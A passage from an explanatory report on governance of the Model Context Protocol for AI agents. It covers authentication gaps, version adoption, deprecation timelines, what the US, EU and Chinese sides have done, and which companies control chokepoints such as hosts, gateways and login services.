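Users were still not fully protected. Clients must check the issuer if they receive one, but login services only "should" send it, because many don't yet. If the bank in the example doesn't send its address, the client has nothing to compare and the attack can still work. MCP's maintainers can't fix this themselves, because other companies run the login services. Lauber leaves open the possibility of making the issuer compulsory later.

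Applications that use the SDK may also need new code to pass it the issuer. Lauber warned that some logins would fail until developers added this code. One proposed change to the TypeScript SDK would have avoided these failures by skipping the check when an application did not supply the issuer. Existing applications, including Cloudflare's library for building agents, would have kept working, but without protection until their developers updated them.

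### Old servers and new rules

Cloud companies and toolmakers announced support for the July specification within days, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP*. Anthropic also began adding it to its Claude products. These announcements come from the companies most eager to change, so they are weak evidence of whether others updated their servers.

MCP launched in November 2024 with no login rules, and every revision since has tightened its requirements. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) argues that servers from the first year probably still rely on outdated assumptions, but gives no count. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan that had found more than 21,000 publicly accessible MCP endpoints by May 2026. The specification makes its login system optional, and many servers require no login, so better login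 rules don't protect them until their operators turn logins on.

Servers can also keep using old versions of MCP indefinitely. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) notes that the specification allows servers to support both old and new versions and sets no date for retiring the old ones. It also cites earlier research that found a few large operators accounted for much of the early uptake of TLS 1.3, a version of the web's main encryption protocol. If MCP follows the same pattern, most calls could soon use the new version while thousands of small servers still use the old one. Adoption would then look much slower when measured by servers than by calls.

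### Stability and the speed of repair

The maintainers adopted the notice policy partly because their earlier changes had been unpredictable. In 2025 they added a way to send several messages together and removed it one revision later, with no notice period. But at a meeting in New York in March 2026, large users of MCP described indefinite support for old versions as "corrosive tech debt". Every version a product supports adds code to test, and attackers may find a weakness in that code.

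If the maintainers remove an unsafe feature at once, products that depend on it can't move to the new specification, and their makers may stay on the old version and miss other security improvements. Waiting a year gives more products time to change, but it also lets attackers use the feature for another year.

The policy allows a shorter period when a feature poses an active security risk, such as a flaw attackers are already exploiting, and nobody can repair it in place. Even then, at least 90 days must pass between the revision that marks the feature as deprecated and its removal.

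In practice the wait may be longer, because the maintainers remove features from the specification only when they publish a new revision. They postponed the next revision from December 2026 to 30 March 2027 and plan another for September. They can therefore remove a feature they deprecated in July 2026 no earlier than September 2027, about 14 months later. If they deprecate an unsafe feature in March, its 90 days would end in June, but it could stay in the specification until September unless they publish an extra revision.

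The revision schedule also limits when new security rules can be added. In mid-January, the maintainers will stop accepting changes for the March revision. A proposal like Lauber's that missed this date would have to wait about eight months for the September revision.

These delays don't apply to ordinary bugs in the SDKs. Maintainers can fix those at any time if they accept them as bugs, which Anthropic did not do with the issue OX Security reported. Host makers can also move faster. If ChatGPT and Claude stopped connecting to servers that used an unsafe feature, most developers would have to change their servers quickly, even if the specification still allowed the feature.

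### What governments have done

The US government has mostly encouraged industry to write the rules. On 17 February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops technical standards, launched AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three parts of the work:

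- helping industry develop standards for agents and strengthening US leadership in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source protocols that communities of developers maintain
- researching the security and identity of AI agents

NIST began with two consultations, one on securing agents and one on how agents should identify themselves and obtain permission to act. It also planned meetings, starting in April, on what was holding back the use of agents in particular industries. In October NIST joined the Agentic AI Foundation as an Associate member, which gives it access to discussions but no vote. The initiative does not require any company to use MCP or make it safer.

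The US National Security Agency (NSA) published security guidance on MCP in May 2026. According to Dhamsania, it favours using a layer in front of all servers, such as a gateway, to check identity and permissions and keep records. The guidance is advisory, so companies may ignore it.

Since March 2025, MCP has had a standard way to prove who is calling. The weakness is that server operators can choose not to use it. Dhamsania also writes that MCP "never standardized how you prove who's calling", which is too strong, since Dhamsania's own list of revisions includes the March 2025 change.

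The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act binds some of these companies, although it is not about agents. The EU adopted it in October 2024, a month before MCP appeared. The Act requires makers of software sold in the EU to deal with security flaws in their products. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. A company that sells a desktop application with MCP support would normally have these duties. Organisations that support open-source software for commercial use, probably including the Linux Foundation, have lighter duties and face no fines.

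Chinese companies have taken part through the same foundation as their American competitors. Huawei and Lenovo became Gold members in February 2026, Alibaba in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Ant Group in October. These business decisions do not commit the Chinese government. Chinese developers also started a separate open protocol, the Agent Network Protocol. It helps agents find and communicate with one another, so it is closer to Google's A2A than to MCP.

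### Power over a network's hubs

"Weaponized Interdependence", a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, suggests where governments could apply more pressure. It argues that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect where most others already are. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off from it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect.

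Their main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace money going to terrorists. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe. Those banks could still write a payment message in the right format but could no longer send it through the network other banks used.

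Whoever controls the MCP specification controls the message format, but other companies own the systems that the messages pass through.

| Layer | What its owner can see | Whom its owner can exclude | How others can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | No one's calls | Nobody directly, though it can drop a feature they need | Keep the old version or change a copy |
| SDK | Normally nothing, because it runs on other people's machines | Nobody directly | Edit the code or write another library |
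| Registry | Which tools people look up | A tool's publisher | Use another catalogue or a direct link |
| Login system | Who connects to which service | Any employee or agent at a customer | Use a service outside the system |
| Gateway | The calls that pass through it | Any agent behind it | Use a route that bypasses it |
| Host | The whole conversation | Any server, and any customer of the host | Change to another host |

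The host's maker has the most power both to see what agents do and to block it. It can see what the user asked for and what every tool returned, unless the host runs entirely on the customer's own machines, and it can refuse to connect to a server. A login provider sees less but can cut off all of a customer's agents at once.

Many of the largest hosts and login companies are American, so the US government has legal power over them. If it wanted to stop a foreign company's agents, it would have little reason to ask MCP's maintainers for help. Huawei has been under US export restrictions since 2019 and is still a Gold member of the foundation. But Anthropic announced in September 2025 that it would stop serving majority Chinese-owned companies wherever they operated, so these companies can use every part of MCP but cannot use Claude as their host.

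Farrell and Newman wrote about states, and Anthropic made this decision as a company. But a government could order a host maker to do the same, or ask it for records of what agents had done. Both would be much harder with companies that run their own hosts and open-weight models, which anyone can download.

### Copying the protocol and leaving it

MCP's open licence lets anyone copy the specification and the SDKs, change them and publish the result under another name. So if Anthropic's employees misused their veto, the other companies could continue developing the protocol without them. This right to copy is the main reason that controlling the specification gives so little power to exclude anyone.

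But a copy without users has little value. In the earlier example of 10 applications and 100 tools, an application that switched to an incompatible version would lose access to all 100 tools until their developers supported it. The developers would probably do that extra work to reach ChatGPT, but probably not to reach a small company's product.

The threat to leave is therefore credible mainly when it comes from the largest host makers, several of which already have seats on the foundation's board or engineers among the maintainers. Small developers have the same legal right, but it gives them much less influence, so they depend on one of the large companies sharing their objection.

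Leaving MCP could become easier. Applications can support two protocols during a transition, as many will now support both old and new versions of MCP, and a gateway can translate between similar formats. AI coding tools help write most new MCP servers, and they could adapt existing servers to another protocol with much less work than a few years ago. Even after the messages were translated, administrators would need to check that each login rule and permission meant the same thing under the new protocol.
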